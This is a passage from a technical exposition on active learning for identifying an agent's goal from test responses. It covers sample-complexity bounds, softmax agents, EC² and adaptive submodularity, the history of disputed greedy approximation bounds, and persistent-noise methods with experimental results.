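The lower bound compares what the same plan does under the two goals. At δ = 0.01, the probability that the tester names g must differ by at least 0.98 between the two cases. But n runs with a total divergence of nD can change the probability of any event by at most √(nD/2), a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. Here that is about 2ε√n, so

n ≥ (0.98/(2ε))² ≈ 0.24/ε².

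For ε = 0.05 she needs at least 96 runs. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses the same argument for a fair coin and a slightly biased one.

This version of the bound hardly changes as δ shrinks. A lemma in Hanneke and Moran (2026), *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, gives a bound that grows as δ shrinks. If the two goals are equally likely and n is below ln(1/(8δ))/(8ε²), any rule for naming a goal is wrong with probability above δ. The minimum rises to 127 runs for ε = 0.05 and 3,158 for ε = 0.01.

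Both calculations assume a fixed number of runs. Plans that stop early still need the 4.50 nats of evidence calculated earlier, a requirement that also follows from a lemma in *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014). Each test provides at most 0.020 nats per run, so every plan averages at least 224 runs. Choosing among the tests doesn't lower this minimum, because they all provide the same evidence.

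A tester can almost reach this limit by repeating any one of the tests until one response leads by 23. This takes 225 runs on average and gives the wrong answer slightly less than 1% of the time. If she fixed the number of runs in advance, she would need about 540 for similar accuracy.

Rarity can also multiply the number of tests needed to detect a faint difference. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (2016) considers a large supply of coins, a small share w of which are biased differently from the rest. The tester wants to find one of these unusual coins but can only recognise it by flipping it. When unusual coins are rare enough, any procedure needs at least on the order of 1/(w · D) flips on average. If one coin in a hundred lands heads 55% of the time and the others 45%, that is on the order of 5,000 flips. Knowing which coin to flip would remove the factor of 100, but not the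 factor of 1/D.

### Agents that choose by softmax

Slight differences in probability arise naturally if an agent chooses at random but favours more valuable options. A *softmax* agent picks each option with probability proportional to e^(β · value). The number β, called the *inverse temperature*, measures how consistently the agent follows its goal. At β = 0 it is equally likely to pick any option, and at large β it almost always picks the best one.

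With two options whose values differ by Δ, the agent picks the better one with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

Suppose the two candidate goals disagree about which option is better, but both put the gap at Δ. The agent then picks the first option with probability p under one goal and 1 − p under the other. These probabilities differ by 2p − 1 = tanh(βΔ/2), and ln(p/(1 − p)) is βΔ. The formula for mirror-image probabilities is the product of the two, so

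D = βΔ · tanh(βΔ/2).

When βΔ is small, this is about (βΔ)²/2. Doubling the stakes of the choice then cuts the number of runs to about a quarter. When βΔ is large, D is close to βΔ, so further increases help less. At δ = 0.01 the numbers are:

| βΔ | Probability of the better option | D in nats | Leading term in runs | Average runs with a lead rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 51% | 0.0008 | 5,757 | 5,636 |
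| 0.2 | 55% | 0.020 | 231 | 226 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.079 | 58 | 60 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.52 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 98% | 3.86 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The last column gives values for the rule that stops once one option leads by enough for 99% confidence. These values are above the leading term when βΔ is large because the lead has to be a whole number.

The tester usually can't change β, but she may be able to change Δ. If she offers the agent ten coins instead of one, and the agent values coins in proportion to their number, Δ is ten times as large. Separating a pair of goals then takes about 60 runs instead of the 5,757 needed at βΔ = 0.04.

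Raising the stakes is less useful when both goals favour the same option. Suppose βΔ is 1 under the true goal and 2 under the other. The leading term is then 56 runs. Doubling the stakes lowers it to 36, but quadrupling the original stakes raises it to 85, because the agent now picks the same option almost every time under either goal.

### One close pair on a long list

A single pair of close goals can determine the worst case for the whole list. In the threshold table with an error rate of 0.1, the rule that repeats each test until one response leads by three takes about 11 runs. A ninth goal, 5′, might match goal 5 on all seven detours and differ only on an eighth test, where goal 5 predicts "yes" 55% of the time and goal 5′ predicts it 45%. If the search leads to this pair, the tester needs roughly 225 more runs to choose between them, so the worst case rises to about 236.

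How much the extra runs add to the average number of runs depends on the prior: about 2 if goals 5 and 5′ have a combined probability of 1%, and 50 if all nine goals are equally likely. With the 1% prior, a tester who cares only about her average error could skip the extra runs, because guessing between 5 and 5′ would add about half a percentage point to her probability of error. She needs them only if she wants to be right 99% of the time whichever goal is true.

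Closeness also matters more than length when the tester runs random tests and names the goal that mispredicts the fewest responses. Hanneke and Moran bound her probability of missing the best of N goals by

2N · e^(−nm²/2),

where n is the number of tests and m is the difference in error rate between the best goal and the next best. With eight goals, m = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, 1,476 tests are enough. Doubling the length of the list adds 139 tests to this guarantee, while halving m adds more than 4,400.

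### Heavy noise and the value of choosing tests

The structure of the list can matter much less when responses are very noisy. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang find that lists with the same VC dimension then need about the same number of tests. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations on which the goals produce every possible pattern of responses. It is 1 for both the threshold table and the trigger table, because no threshold goal refuses a short detour and accepts a longer one, and no trigger goal deviates in two situations. Without noise, however, thresholds are much easier to search than triggers, as their star numbers of 2 and 7 reflect.

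In one of the paper's noise models, the true goal predicts the likelier response in every situation, and a share ν of responses differ from its prediction. The tester may name any goal that mispredicts at most a share r more of the responses than the true goal does. If the VC dimension is v and the star number is s, she needs about

v · ν²/r² + min(s, v/r)

tests, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Random testing needs about v · (ν + r)/r². With v = 1 and r = 1%, the formulas give:

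| Noise ν | Thresholds | Very long trigger list | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 104 | 300 |
| 25% | 627 | 725 | 2,600 |

These figures are useful only for comparison, because the omitted factors may be large. At 2% noise, choosing tests well reduces the number needed fifty-fold for thresholds but only three-fold for triggers, compared with random testing. At 25% noise, the reduction is about four-fold for both. The number of tests needed to average out the noise, v · ν²/r², is the same for both lists, and it dominates the total once ν is above √r. Above that level, choosing tests well reduces the total by a factor of roughly 1/ν. At a fixed noise level, the number of tests grows as 1/r² for both methods, so choosing tests no longer gives an exponential advantage on easy lists.

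The paper's other main result covers *Tsybakov noise*, which limits how common situations close to a coin flip can be. The share of situations where the probability of "yes" is within γ of 1/2 is at most a multiple of γ^(a/(1−a)), so a lower a allows more noise. For a up to 1/2, the number of tests grows as v/r^(2−2a) whatever the star number, while random testing needs on the order of v/r^(2−a). With a = 1/2 and r = 1%, choosing tests adaptively reduces the number needed by a factor of about ten on every list. Above a = 1/2, easy and hard lists again need different numbers of tests. Adaptive choice is still better than random testing in both cases, which surprised researchers because earlier bounds showed no improvement for hard lists.

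To save tests, the tester samples responses from similar situations until the majority is clear, but moves on if this takes too long. Skipping these situations adds little to the error rate, because a wrong prediction counts for little when the response is nearly a coin flip. If she has to name the exact goal, she can't skip them, and the number of tests again depends on the structure of the list. With an error rate of 45% on every test, the leading term at δ = 0.01 is about 460 runs for most threshold goals, but 1,600 for an agent with none of seven triggers.

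Hanneke and Yang could not show the same general improvement when no goal on the list predicts the likelier response everywhere. Their upper bound for that case still contained the star number. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes such factors from the bound's leading term. For every list, that term is the number of random tests needed multiplied by a factor proportional to the best goal's error rate. Choosing tests therefore saves many tests if the best goal mispredicts few responses, even if no goal is exactly right, but saves few if the best goal is wrong nearly half the time.

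### Treating close goals as one

The obvious way to avoid using many tests on two nearly indistinguishable goals is to stop trying to separate them. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) applies a similar idea to individual predictions. Its algorithm may decline to predict a response, but only when the response is close to a coin flip. This reduces the number of tests by an exponential factor compared with methods that must always answer, and keeps the algorithm from using its tests on the noisiest cases.

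The equivalent for goals is to merge close rows of the response table. If the tester merges goals 5 and 5′, her worst case drops from about 236 runs back to about 11. Confusing the two would change her predictions for the eighth test by ten percentage points and leave the other seven unchanged. Few decisions would depend on such a small difference, and the 225 runs saved may be more useful elsewhere.

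When merging goals, the tester should limit the largest distance between any two goals in a group, not just the distance between neighbours, because small differences add up. On a list of 1,001 thresholds, each goal may disagree with the next in only 0.1% of situations. If she merged every pair of neighbours, all 1,001 goals would end up in one group, including the goal of never taking the coin and the goal of always taking it.

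A harder problem is that goals may be close only in the situations the tester uses. A softmax agent with βΔ = 0.2 picks the first option 55% of the time under one goal and 45% under the other. If the agent later faces the same choice with stakes 20 times as high, the probabilities become 98% and 2%, and a tester who merged the goals can't predict what it will do. Similarly, a trigger that appears in 0.1% of test situations may appear in 20% of the situations where the agent is eventually used. Wang and Dughmi make a related point about designed tests. If a tester knows nothing about the distribution of situations, it may lie entirely outside the points she has tested, which would make her observations uninformative.

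The response table can include situations that are too dangerous or expensive to run, so before merging two goals, the tester can compare their predictions there too. If they differ, she should look for a safe test with higher stakes, since at βΔ = 4 about two runs would separate the softmax goals. If no such test exists, she can stop at the same point as if she had merged them, but report that both remain possible. This takes no extra tests and preserves the warning that the agent's behaviour at high stakes is unknown. Merging is safer when the goals also agree closely wherever her predictions will matter. She has to judge this before using an algorithm that searches for the right group of goals, because such algorithms take the groups as given.

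## Identifying a group of goals: edge cutting and adaptive submodularity

A tester often needs to know only what kind of goal an agent has. She may have merged goals that predict almost the same behaviour, or sorted the goals by how she would respond to them, such as by approving or restricting the agent. Golovin and colleagues call this task *equivalence class determination*. The tester divides the candidate goals into groups, with each goal in exactly one group, and stops as soon as all the goals in the version space belong to the same group, even if several remain. If every goal has a group to itself, the task is exact identification. Bellala, Bhavnani and Scott studied the same problem at about the same time, under the name "group identification".

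Responses are again free of error, except in the experiments at the end of this section.

The number of tests that grouping saves depends on the groups. In the trigger table, learning whether the agent has trigger 7 takes one test. Learning whether it has any trigger takes as many tests as finding its exact goal, because goal 0 remains possible until the agent deviates or has gone through all seven situations. In the threshold table, one test shows whether the agent accepts a 5-step detour, but learning whether its threshold is odd or even takes three, because the remaining goals are always neighbours on the scale and so include both odd and even numbers until only one is left.

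### How GBS wastes tests

Suppose the tester wants to know whether the agent has trigger 7, so goal 7 is one group and goals 0 to 6 are the other. GBS does not take the groups into account, so it still scores all seven situations equally, because each separates one goal from the other seven. Yet situation 7 alone would show whether the agent has trigger 7.

Under a uniform prior, the tester needs 4.375 tests on average if she tries the situations in order and 3 if she breaks ties at random. With 999 possible triggers, random tie-breaking takes about 334 tests on average, while the best plan still takes one. Golovin and colleagues use a similar example, in which an unlucky order takes about n/2 tests for n goals.

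Breaking ties in favour of situation 7 would fix this example, but GBS can still choose badly when there is no tie. Suppose the tester adds a situation in which goals 1 to 4 all make the agent deviate. GBS now picks the new situation outright, because it splits the goals four against four. But half the time the agent does not deviate, which leaves goals 0, 5, 6 and 7, and the tester still doesn't know whether the agent has trigger 7.

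### Measuring information about the group

An alternative is to run the test that gives the most information, on average, about which group contains the true goal. In the trigger example, this rule picks situation 7 first, but Golovin and colleagues prove that it can take far more tests than necessary. Their proof uses the following family of tables.

An agent wants one of 1,024 objects, and the tester wants to know which. Each object has a ten-digit binary number, and each digit has its own test. A straightforward agent responds "yes" if that digit of its object's number is 1, and a contrary agent gives the opposite answer. Another test shows whether the agent is contrary. A further 1,024 slow tests each show whether the agent wants one particular object. Each of the 2,048 combinations of object and type is an equally likely goal, and the two goals that share an object form a group.

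A good plan first finds out whether the agent is contrary and then tests the ten digits, which takes 11 tests. But none of these tests gives any information about the object if the tester runs it first. A "yes" on a digit test may come from a straightforward agent whose digit is 1 or a contrary agent whose digit is 0, so every object remains equally likely. A slow test gives a little information, so the rule picks one of those. The same comparison applies after each slow test, so the tester goes through the objects one by one, which takes about 512 tests on average.

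The same problem affects rules based on the *value of information*, which here means the expected reduction in the chance of naming the wrong group. Golovin and colleagues prove that any rule scoring tests only by their effect on the groups' probabilities can need on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the best plan.

### The EC² algorithm

Golovin and colleagues' own rule, *EC²* (short for "equivalence class edge cutting"), uses edges between pairs of goals, as Dasgupta's splitting index does. It includes only pairs that the tester has to separate:

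1. Draw an edge between every two goals in different groups. Its weight is the product of their prior probabilities.
2. For each test and each possible response, add up the weights of the edges that the response would cut by ruling out at least one of their two goals.
3. Average these totals over the possible responses, using their current probabilities, and run the test with the highest average. If tests have different costs, use the average per unit of cost.
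4. Stop when no edges remain.

In the trigger table, when the task is to tell goal 7 from the rest, seven edges join goal 7 to the other goals. Under a uniform prior, each edge weighs 1/8 · 1/8 = 1/64, so the total weight is 7/64. A deviation in situation 7 rules out all the other goals, and the absence of a deviation rules out goal 7. Either response cuts all seven edges, so the gain from testing situation 7 is 7/64.

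Now take situation 1. A deviation, which has probability 1/8, leaves only goal 1 and cuts all seven edges. Otherwise, the response rules out only goal 1 and cuts one edge. The expected gain is

1/8 · 7/64 + 7/8 · 1/64 = 7/256,

a quarter of the gain from situation 7. Situations 2 to 6 have the same gain, so EC² picks situation 7 and finishes in one test. It would still do so if the tester added the situation shared by triggers 1 to 4, which gains 5.5/64.

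EC² also finds a good plan for the 1,024 objects. A digit test rules out one of the two goals for every object. This leaves the objects equally likely but cuts three of the four edges between any two objects, or three quarters of the total weight. A slow test cuts about 0.3% of the weight on average. EC² therefore runs the digit tests and the test for contrariness, 11 tests in all.

The edge weight that remains after a response is half the difference between the square of the total remaining probability and the sum of the squares of the groups' remaining probabilities. The computer can calculate this for a test in one pass through the goals, without listing the edges. With a thousand goals and a thousand tests, choosing the next test takes about a million steps, while checking every pair of goals for each test would take about half a billion.

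### Adaptive submodularity

EC² looks only one test ahead, so it could miss tests that are useful only in combination. The edge weights prevent this because they have a property that Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, define for adaptive plans in general. Let Δ(t | ψ) be the expected gain from test t after the tester has seen responses ψ. The gain is *adaptive submodular* if

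Δ(t | ψ) ≥ Δ(t | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the responses in ψ and possibly more. In other words, a test's expected gain never grows as the tester observes more responses.

In the trigger example, situation 2 has an expected gain of 0.0273 at the start. This falls to 0.0268 if the agent doesn't deviate in situation 1, and to zero if it does, because no edges remain. By contrast, the information a test is expected to provide about the group can rise after other tests. In the example with 1,024 objects, a digit test provides no information about the object at first, but provides one bit once the tester knows whether the agent is contrary.

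To prove adaptive submodularity for edge weights, Golovin and colleagues count the remaining goals in each group that predict each response to a test. The test always cuts an edge between goals that predict different responses, and it cuts an edge between goals that predict the same response only if the agent responds differently. They show that raising any of the counts never lowers the total expected gain. Further responses can only reduce the counts, so they can't increase the gain. This argument assumes a uniform prior. They extend it to any prior whose probabilities are fractions by replacing each goal with equally likely copies, such as three copies of probability 1/10 for a goal of probability 3/10.

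Adaptive submodularity makes the greedy choice nearly optimal because a test's expected gain cannot grow as the search goes on. Suppose the best plan never needs more than k tests. Running that plan from any point in the search would cut all the remaining edges. Since none of its tests is expected to gain more later than now, at least one must have an expected gain now of at least 1/k of the remaining weight. The greedy rule picks a test at least as good, so on average at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of that weight is left afterwards. If the total weight is Q, the average weight remaining after ℓ tests is less than Q · e^(−ℓ/k).

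Let η be the smallest weight that can remain while the search is unfinished, and δ the smallest probability of any goal. If the search is unfinished for even one goal, the average remaining weight is at least δη. The greedy rule therefore finishes within

k · ln(Q/(δη))

tests, rounded up. Golovin and Krause give the worst-case bound as k times ln(Q/(δη)) + 1. For a thousand equally likely goals, EC² thus needs at most about 21 times as many tests in the worst case as the best plan, however the tester groups the goals.

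The property also saves computing time. A test's gain never rises during the search, so the computer doesn't need to recalculate it for any test whose earlier gain is below another test's current gain. Golovin and Krause found that this made the greedy rule 4 to 40 times faster on two sensor selection problems.

### The disputed bound on the average

A bound on the average number of tests is harder to prove, because the best plan may need far more than its average once certain responses have occurred. Golovin and Krause originally claimed that the greedy rule's average cost is at most

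1 + ln(Q/η)

times the best possible. The journal version of their paper, published in 2011, contains this claim.

*Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization* (Nan and Saligrama, 2017) demonstrates a flaw in the proof with five equally likely goals and three tests. The proof follows each goal down the greedy tree to its "stop node", the last point at which the expected value achieved is still below some threshold. It assumes that the stop nodes divide the goals into sets that don't overlap.

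In Nan and Saligrama's example, one response to the first test leaves goals 1, 2 and 3, and the next test separates goal 2 from the other two. The value is 17/25 while three goals remain, 22/25 while two remain, and 1 when one remains. With a threshold of 23/25, the stop node for goal 2 is where goals 1, 2 and 3 remain, and the stop node for goals 1 and 3 is later, where only those two remain. Goals 1 and 3 remain at both nodes, so the proof counts their costs twice and its bound on the total no longer follows. Bellala and colleagues had relied on the same theorem for their guarantee on group identification.

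The flaw invalidated the proof but did not show that the bound was false. Golovin and Krause published a correction with a weaker bound, (1 + ln(Q/η))², that required a stronger form of adaptive submodularity, and they left open whether the original bound was true. In 2021, Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni removed the square, but their bound also grows with the number of available tests and the highest cost of a test.

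Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, proved a bound of

4(1 + ln(Q/η)).

Their proof compares how likely the greedy rule and the best plan are to be unfinished at different times. For tests of equal cost, let a(t) be the probability that the greedy rule is still running after t tests, and o(t) the same probability for the best plan. The sum of a(t) over all t is the greedy rule's average cost, c, and the sum of o(t) is the best average cost, c*. The proof scores each greedy test by its expected gain as a share of the value still missing, and writes L for 1 + ln(Q/η). It then limits the scores in two ways:

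- The shares gained in a single run add up to at most L, so the expected total score from time i onwards is at most L · a(i).
- Suppose the greedy rule is still running at time t, but the best plan would have finished within t/(2L) tests. Those tests would supply all the missing value, so by adaptive submodularity some test now offers a share of at least 2L/t. The expected score at time t is therefore at least (a(t) − o(t/(2L))) · 2L/t.

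Summing both bounds over all starting times i gives L · c ≥ 2L · (c − 2L · c*), which simplifies to c ≤ 4L · c*.

Two years later, Harris and Nagarajan's *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) showed that both of Golovin and Krause's bounds on the average are false. In their example, four hidden coins each show heads with probability 0.28, and the tester needs one successful test. Test A succeeds if coin 1 or coin 2 shows heads, test B if coin 3 or coin 4 does, and test C if coin 1 or coin 3 does. These three tests cost 1 unit each. Test D always succeeds but costs 3.6 units.

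Tests A, B and C are equally likely to succeed at first, so the greedy rule may start with C, and a slight change in costs would force it to. If C fails, coins 1 and 3 both show tails, which makes A and B less likely to succeed. The best plan runs A, then B, then D, stopping at the first success, and costs 2.50 units on average. The greedy plan runs C first and costs 2.88 on average, about 15% more. The only possible values are 0 and 1, so Q/η = 1 and its logarithm is zero. Both the original bound and the squared bound would then require the greedy plan to be optimal. Harris and Nagarajan used a computer search to find another example, in which the greedy plan costs 1.3 times as much as the best plan.

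The table below shows the history of the bound. The last column uses Q/η = 1,000,000, the ratio's upper limit for EC² with a thousand equally likely goals.

| Source | Greedy average divided by best average | Status | Limit for 1,000 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golovin and Krause, original | 1 + ln(Q/η) | false in general | 15 |
| Golovin and Krause, corrected | (1 + ln(Q/η))² | false in general | 219 |
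| Al-Thani and colleagues | 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) | proved | 59 |

The squared bound is larger than Al-Thani and colleagues' bound when Q/η is above e³, or about 20. For problems that meet their conditions, the squared bound therefore still holds above that point, and only problems with a smaller Q/η can violate it.

### What is left of the guarantee for EC²

In a proof that no longer holds, Golovin and colleagues used the original theorem to derive that the average cost of EC² is at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the best possible, where p_min is the smallest prior probability of any goal. The edges have a total weight of at most 1, and each weighs at least p_min², so ln(Q/η) is at most 2 ln(1/p_min).

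Al-Thani and colleagues' theorem appears to fill the gap, although EC² is not among the applications they describe. The theorem requires a measure of progress that depends only on the responses observed, never falls, reaches the same maximum whichever goal is true, and is adaptive submodular. The weight of the edges cut has all four properties, provided that no two goals in different groups have the same row. The average cost of EC² is then at most

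4(1 + 2 ln(1/p_min))

times the best possible, which is four times the original limit. Harris and Nagarajan's example is not a problem of grouping goals, so EC² may still satisfy its original bound. For exact identification, Dasgupta's guarantee for the greedy rule doesn't depend on any of these theorems.

For adaptive submodular problems in general, the smallest valid constant in front of 1 + ln(Q/η) is between 1.3 and 4. No later work seems to have narrowed this range. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can avoid the logarithm, because set cover is a special case.

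Al-Thani and colleagues' theorem also covers the average of the squared cost, which gives more weight to unusually long searches. The same greedy rule keeps this average to at most 27(1 + ln(Q/η))² times the lowest possible. In practice, the rule may do much better than these limits. When they used it to identify toxins from their symptoms in ten versions of a dataset, its average number of tests was always less than 4% above a lower bound.

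### Classifying people by how they choose between gambles

EC² becomes impractical when responses are random. A softmax agent can give any response to any test, so each candidate goal could produce any complete pattern of responses. EC² would have to treat each pattern as a separate row, and 30 yes-or-no tests already produce more than a billion patterns.

Golovin and colleagues therefore propose a faster approximation called *EffECXtive*. It keeps only the current probability of each candidate and picks the test with the highest expected value of

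Σ p(h | responses)²

after the next response. This is the collision probability from Dasgupta's proof, calculated here from the current probabilities, and it reaches 1 when the tester is certain.

The approximation loses some of EC²'s advantage in choosing tests that help only in combination. In the example with 1,024 objects, suppose the candidates are the objects and the tester treats contrariness as noise. A digit test run first doesn't change the objects' probabilities, so EffECXtive gives it no value either and would test the objects one at a time.

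Golovin and colleagues used EffECXtive to find out which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between gambles:

- *Expected value*: the person prefers the gamble with the higher average payoff.
- *Prospect theory*: losses count for more than gains of the same size, and the person distorts probabilities.
- *Mean-variance-skewness*: the person weighs the average payoff against how much payoffs vary and how lopsided they are.
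- *Constant relative risk aversion*: each extra dollar is worth less to the person, at a rate set by a single parameter.

Each test offered two gambles with possible payoffs of −$10, $0 and $10, and the response was the gamble chosen. In the first set of simulations, every theory had fixed parameters, and a softmax rule generated the choices for 1,000 randomly drawn true theories. Golovin and colleagues compared EffECXtive with five other ways to choose tests: information gain, value of information, GBS, random choice and *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the test whose response is hardest to predict.

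EffECXtive identified the true theory significantly more accurately than information gain, which did better than random choice. The other three methods did significantly worse than random choice. Uncertainty sampling has a weakness with softmax responses. If all four theories rate two gambles as almost equal, the response is almost random, so the method favours that test even though the result provides almost no evidence about which theory is right.

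The second set of simulations allowed three values for each parameter, which gave 58 versions of the four theories. The tester only had to identify the right theory, which is a group of versions. Over 500 simulated people, EffECXtive and information gain both did significantly better than random choice, but information gain was now slightly ahead. Golovin and colleagues suggest that the wider parameter ranges made the theories harder to tell apart and violated some of EffECXtive's assumptions. So EffECXtive's advantage depended on knowing the parameters precisely.

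Finally, 11 people each made 30 choices selected by EffECXtive in real time, and were paid based on one of their choices, picked at random. Expected value best described seven of them, prospect theory two, and the other two theories one each. (The paper gives the first count as "7 out of 10", but the counts add up to 11.) Golovin and colleagues were not surprised that expected value came first, because their subjects had strong quantitative skills, and they caution that drawing conclusions about the theories would require a larger sample.

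The simulations are better evidence that the method works, because the true theory was known. For the human subjects, the procedure could only pick the best of four theories, even if a person followed none of them.

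## Errors that repeat: persistent noise

Sorting candidates into groups also helps when an agent repeats its errors. An agent with a deterministic policy always responds to the same situation in the same way, so the tester can't average out its errors by repeating a test. Such errors are called *persistent noise*.

When an agent samples its responses at random, its errors can vary between runs, and repeating a test averages those errors out. But repetition doesn't help if the agent gives the wrong response on most runs. Suppose an agent accepts a particular detour 80% of the time although its goal predicts a refusal. Repeating that test makes the tester more confident that the goal predicts acceptance.

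### When the table can't absorb an error

Suppose each detour in the threshold table has a 10% chance of producing a persistent error, independently of the other detours. Binary search again finds the right goal 73% of the time, but now the tester can do better only by trying the remaining detours. If all eight goals are equally likely, trying all seven detours and naming the likeliest goal succeeds 76% of the time. The same method succeeds 65% of the time on the trigger table.

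A stricter requirement is to identify the goal with certainty when up to e tests may give wrong responses. This is possible exactly when every two goals differ on at least 2e + 1 tests. If two goals differ on only 2e tests, an agent with the first goal that errs on half of those tests responds exactly like an agent with the second goal that errs on the other half. If the condition holds, the tester can run all the tests and choose the goal that the fewest responses contradict. At most e responses contradict the true goal, and at least e + 1 contradict any other goal.

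Golovin and colleagues consider the case where a single response is flipped. It is then enough for every pair of goals to differ on three tests to identify the agent's goal. Neighbouring threshold goals differ on only one test. If an agent with goal 5 wrongly refuses the 5-step detour, it gives the same responses as an agent with goal 4, and no choice or order of tests can reveal the mistake.

### Five mazes for each detour

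The tester can repair the threshold table by building five different mazes for each detour length. Neighbouring goals then differ on five tests, so she can identify the goal despite any two errors.

If each maze has a 10% chance of misleading the agent, independently of the others, the majority for one length is wrong with probability

10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.9%.

Binary search with several mazes per length is therefore as accurate as it was with the same number of repeated runs under independent noise, but every run now needs a new maze.

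The calculation fails if the mazes share a cause of error. Suppose that for each length, a shared feature, such as floor colour, has a 5% chance of making the agent respond wrongly in every maze. Other errors are independent and bring the total error rate for each maze to 10%, as before. The majority of five is now wrong 5.1% of the time, about six times as often as when all errors were independent. A hundred mazes per length would still leave an error of 5%. The tester therefore gains more from varying the mazes in many ways than from adding similar ones.

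An error that affects all lengths equally can be impossible to detect. An agent with goal 5 that overestimates every distance by one step accepts detours of up to 4 steps in every maze, just like an agent with goal 4. More mazes of the same kind can't distinguish the two agents.

### Replacing each goal with noisy copies

Golovin and colleagues turn a problem with persistent noise into one without noise. They replace each goal with a set of copies, one for every pattern of responses that an agent with that goal might give. If exactly one of m tests gives a wrong response, each goal has m copies, each with a different response flipped. The goal's prior probability is split among its copies. Each copy has a fixed response to every test, so the tester can group the copies by goal and use EC² to find the right group.

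Five mazes for each of seven lengths make 35 tests. If up to two tests may give wrong responses, each goal needs one row with no errors, 35 rows with one error and 595 with two. That makes 631 rows per goal, or 5,048 for all eight goals.

The extra rows make the search longer because the tester has to eliminate every copy of a wrong goal. They also weaken the guarantee for EC², which depends on the probability of the least likely row. If all the rows are equally likely, the upper limit on EC²'s average number of tests rises from about 21 times the best possible average to about 72 times.

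The amount of computation grows faster. If any of the 35 responses may be wrong, each goal has 2³⁵ copies, or about 34 billion. Correlation between errors can lower this number. If the responses to the five mazes of each length are always either all right or all wrong, each goal has only 2⁷ = 128 copies. The reduction works for any pattern of correlation, provided the tester knows the probabilities.

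When any number of responses may be wrong, any goal could produce any pattern of responses, so the tester can't be certain of the goal even after running all the tests. For this case, Golovin and colleagues assign each complete pattern to the decision it would lead to, such as naming the most likely goal. The tester stops once every pattern that is still possible leads to the same decision. She may still be wrong, but running the remaining tests wouldn't change her decision.

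### Known positions, unknown responses

In *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes*, Jia, Navidi and colleagues (2023) avoid listing the copies one by one. Each cell of their table contains "yes", "no" or a star. A star stands for a fair coin flip whose result stays the same whenever the tester repeats the test. The tester knows which cells contain stars but doesn't know the results of the flips in advance.

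A response rules out only the goals that definitely predict the opposite response, so the true goal always survives. To guarantee that the tester can identify it, Jia and colleagues require that each pair of goals has at least one test for which the two definitely predict opposite responses. The threshold table can therefore contain few stars. For example, if goal 5 has a star at the 5-step detour, no test definitely separates it from goal 4.

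Let c be the largest number of stars for any goal, and r the largest number for any test. A goal with c stars has 2^c copies, so N goals have at most N · 2^c. Without noise, efficient algorithms such as Zhuo and Nagarajan's have an average cost within a factor of order log N of the best. With the copies included, log N becomes

log₂(N · 2^c) = log₂ N + c.

The computer only needs to track how many copies of each goal remain. A test where a goal has a star halves that goal's count, and a response that contradicts the goal's definite prediction reduces it to zero. Jia and colleagues score each test by how evenly it splits the copies and by its expected progress towards ruling out the other goals.

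A second version of the algorithm balances the goals instead of their copies, and its factor is of order r + log N. Choosing the version with the better guarantee gives

min(c, r) + log N,

apart from a constant. The guarantee keeps the same order as in the noise-free case if no goal, or no test, has more than about log N stars. Golovin and colleagues' reduction runs in polynomial time only when c is about that small, whereas Jia and colleagues' algorithms do so for any number of stars.

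Tables that consist mostly of stars need a different method. Suppose there are 1,024 goals, and each test has a definite "yes" for at most 32 of them and a definite "no" for at most 32. One response rules out at most 32 goals, so ruling out the other 1,023 to identify the agent's goal takes at least 32 tests.

On any given test, the true goal probably has a star, which means the response is a coin flip. A random response rules out, on average, half of the remaining goals that have definite responses, so the tester chooses the test with the most definite responses. This method can work badly if the true goal has had few stars on the tests so far. Only a small number of goals can have had so few stars, so the tester checks those goals directly after 1, 2, 4, 8 tests and so on. When each test has at most about √N definite responses of each kind, the average number of tests is within a factor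 of order log N of the minimum, and the probability of a wrong answer is at most 1/N.

### Identifying chemicals with missing results

Jia and colleagues tested their algorithms on WISER, a dataset of 414 chemicals and 78 yes-or-no tests with many unknown results, which they treated as stars. They removed chemicals until some test definitely separated every remaining pair, which left 255. The average numbers of tests under a uniform prior were:

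| Method | Average tests |
|---|---|
| Lower limit from information theory | 7.99 |
| Adaptive, with the guarantee based on r | 8.36 |
| Adaptive, with the guarantee based on c | 9.71 |
| Fixed order, skipping uninformative tests | 9.15 |
| Fixed order | 11.57 |

A test had unknown results for up to 245 chemicals, and a chemical had up to 45 unknown results. The averages were about 31 per test and 9 per chemical. The best algorithm was within 5% of the lower limit, but it had the weaker guarantee of the two versions, so a tester who chose by guarantee would have picked the slower one.

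In a second experiment, the candidates were 234 straight lines that divided 100 random points, and points within a band around a line had random responses. Widening the band from zero to its largest setting increased the best algorithm's average only from 7.91 to 8.00 tests. When the prior strongly favoured some candidates, the algorithm's average was up to 20% above the lower limit.

For the full list of 414 chemicals, Jia and colleagues let the tester stop when no test could definitely separate any two remaining candidates. Reaching that point took an average of 11.8 tests with the best algorithm and 21.3 with a fixed order.

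An unknown result in a dataset may be a definite result that nobody has recorded rather than a coin flip. This could change the average number of tests, but it would not make the adaptive algorithms identify the wrong chemical, because they never use a test to rule out a chemical whose result on that test is unknown. An error in a result recorded as definite would be more serious, since it could eliminate the true chemical.

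### When every cell may be wrong

In the maze example, any response may be wrong, so no pair of goals meets Jia and colleagues' condition. In *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016) study this case for a tester who accepts a small probability of error, δ. She wants to find the right group of candidates, as with EC².

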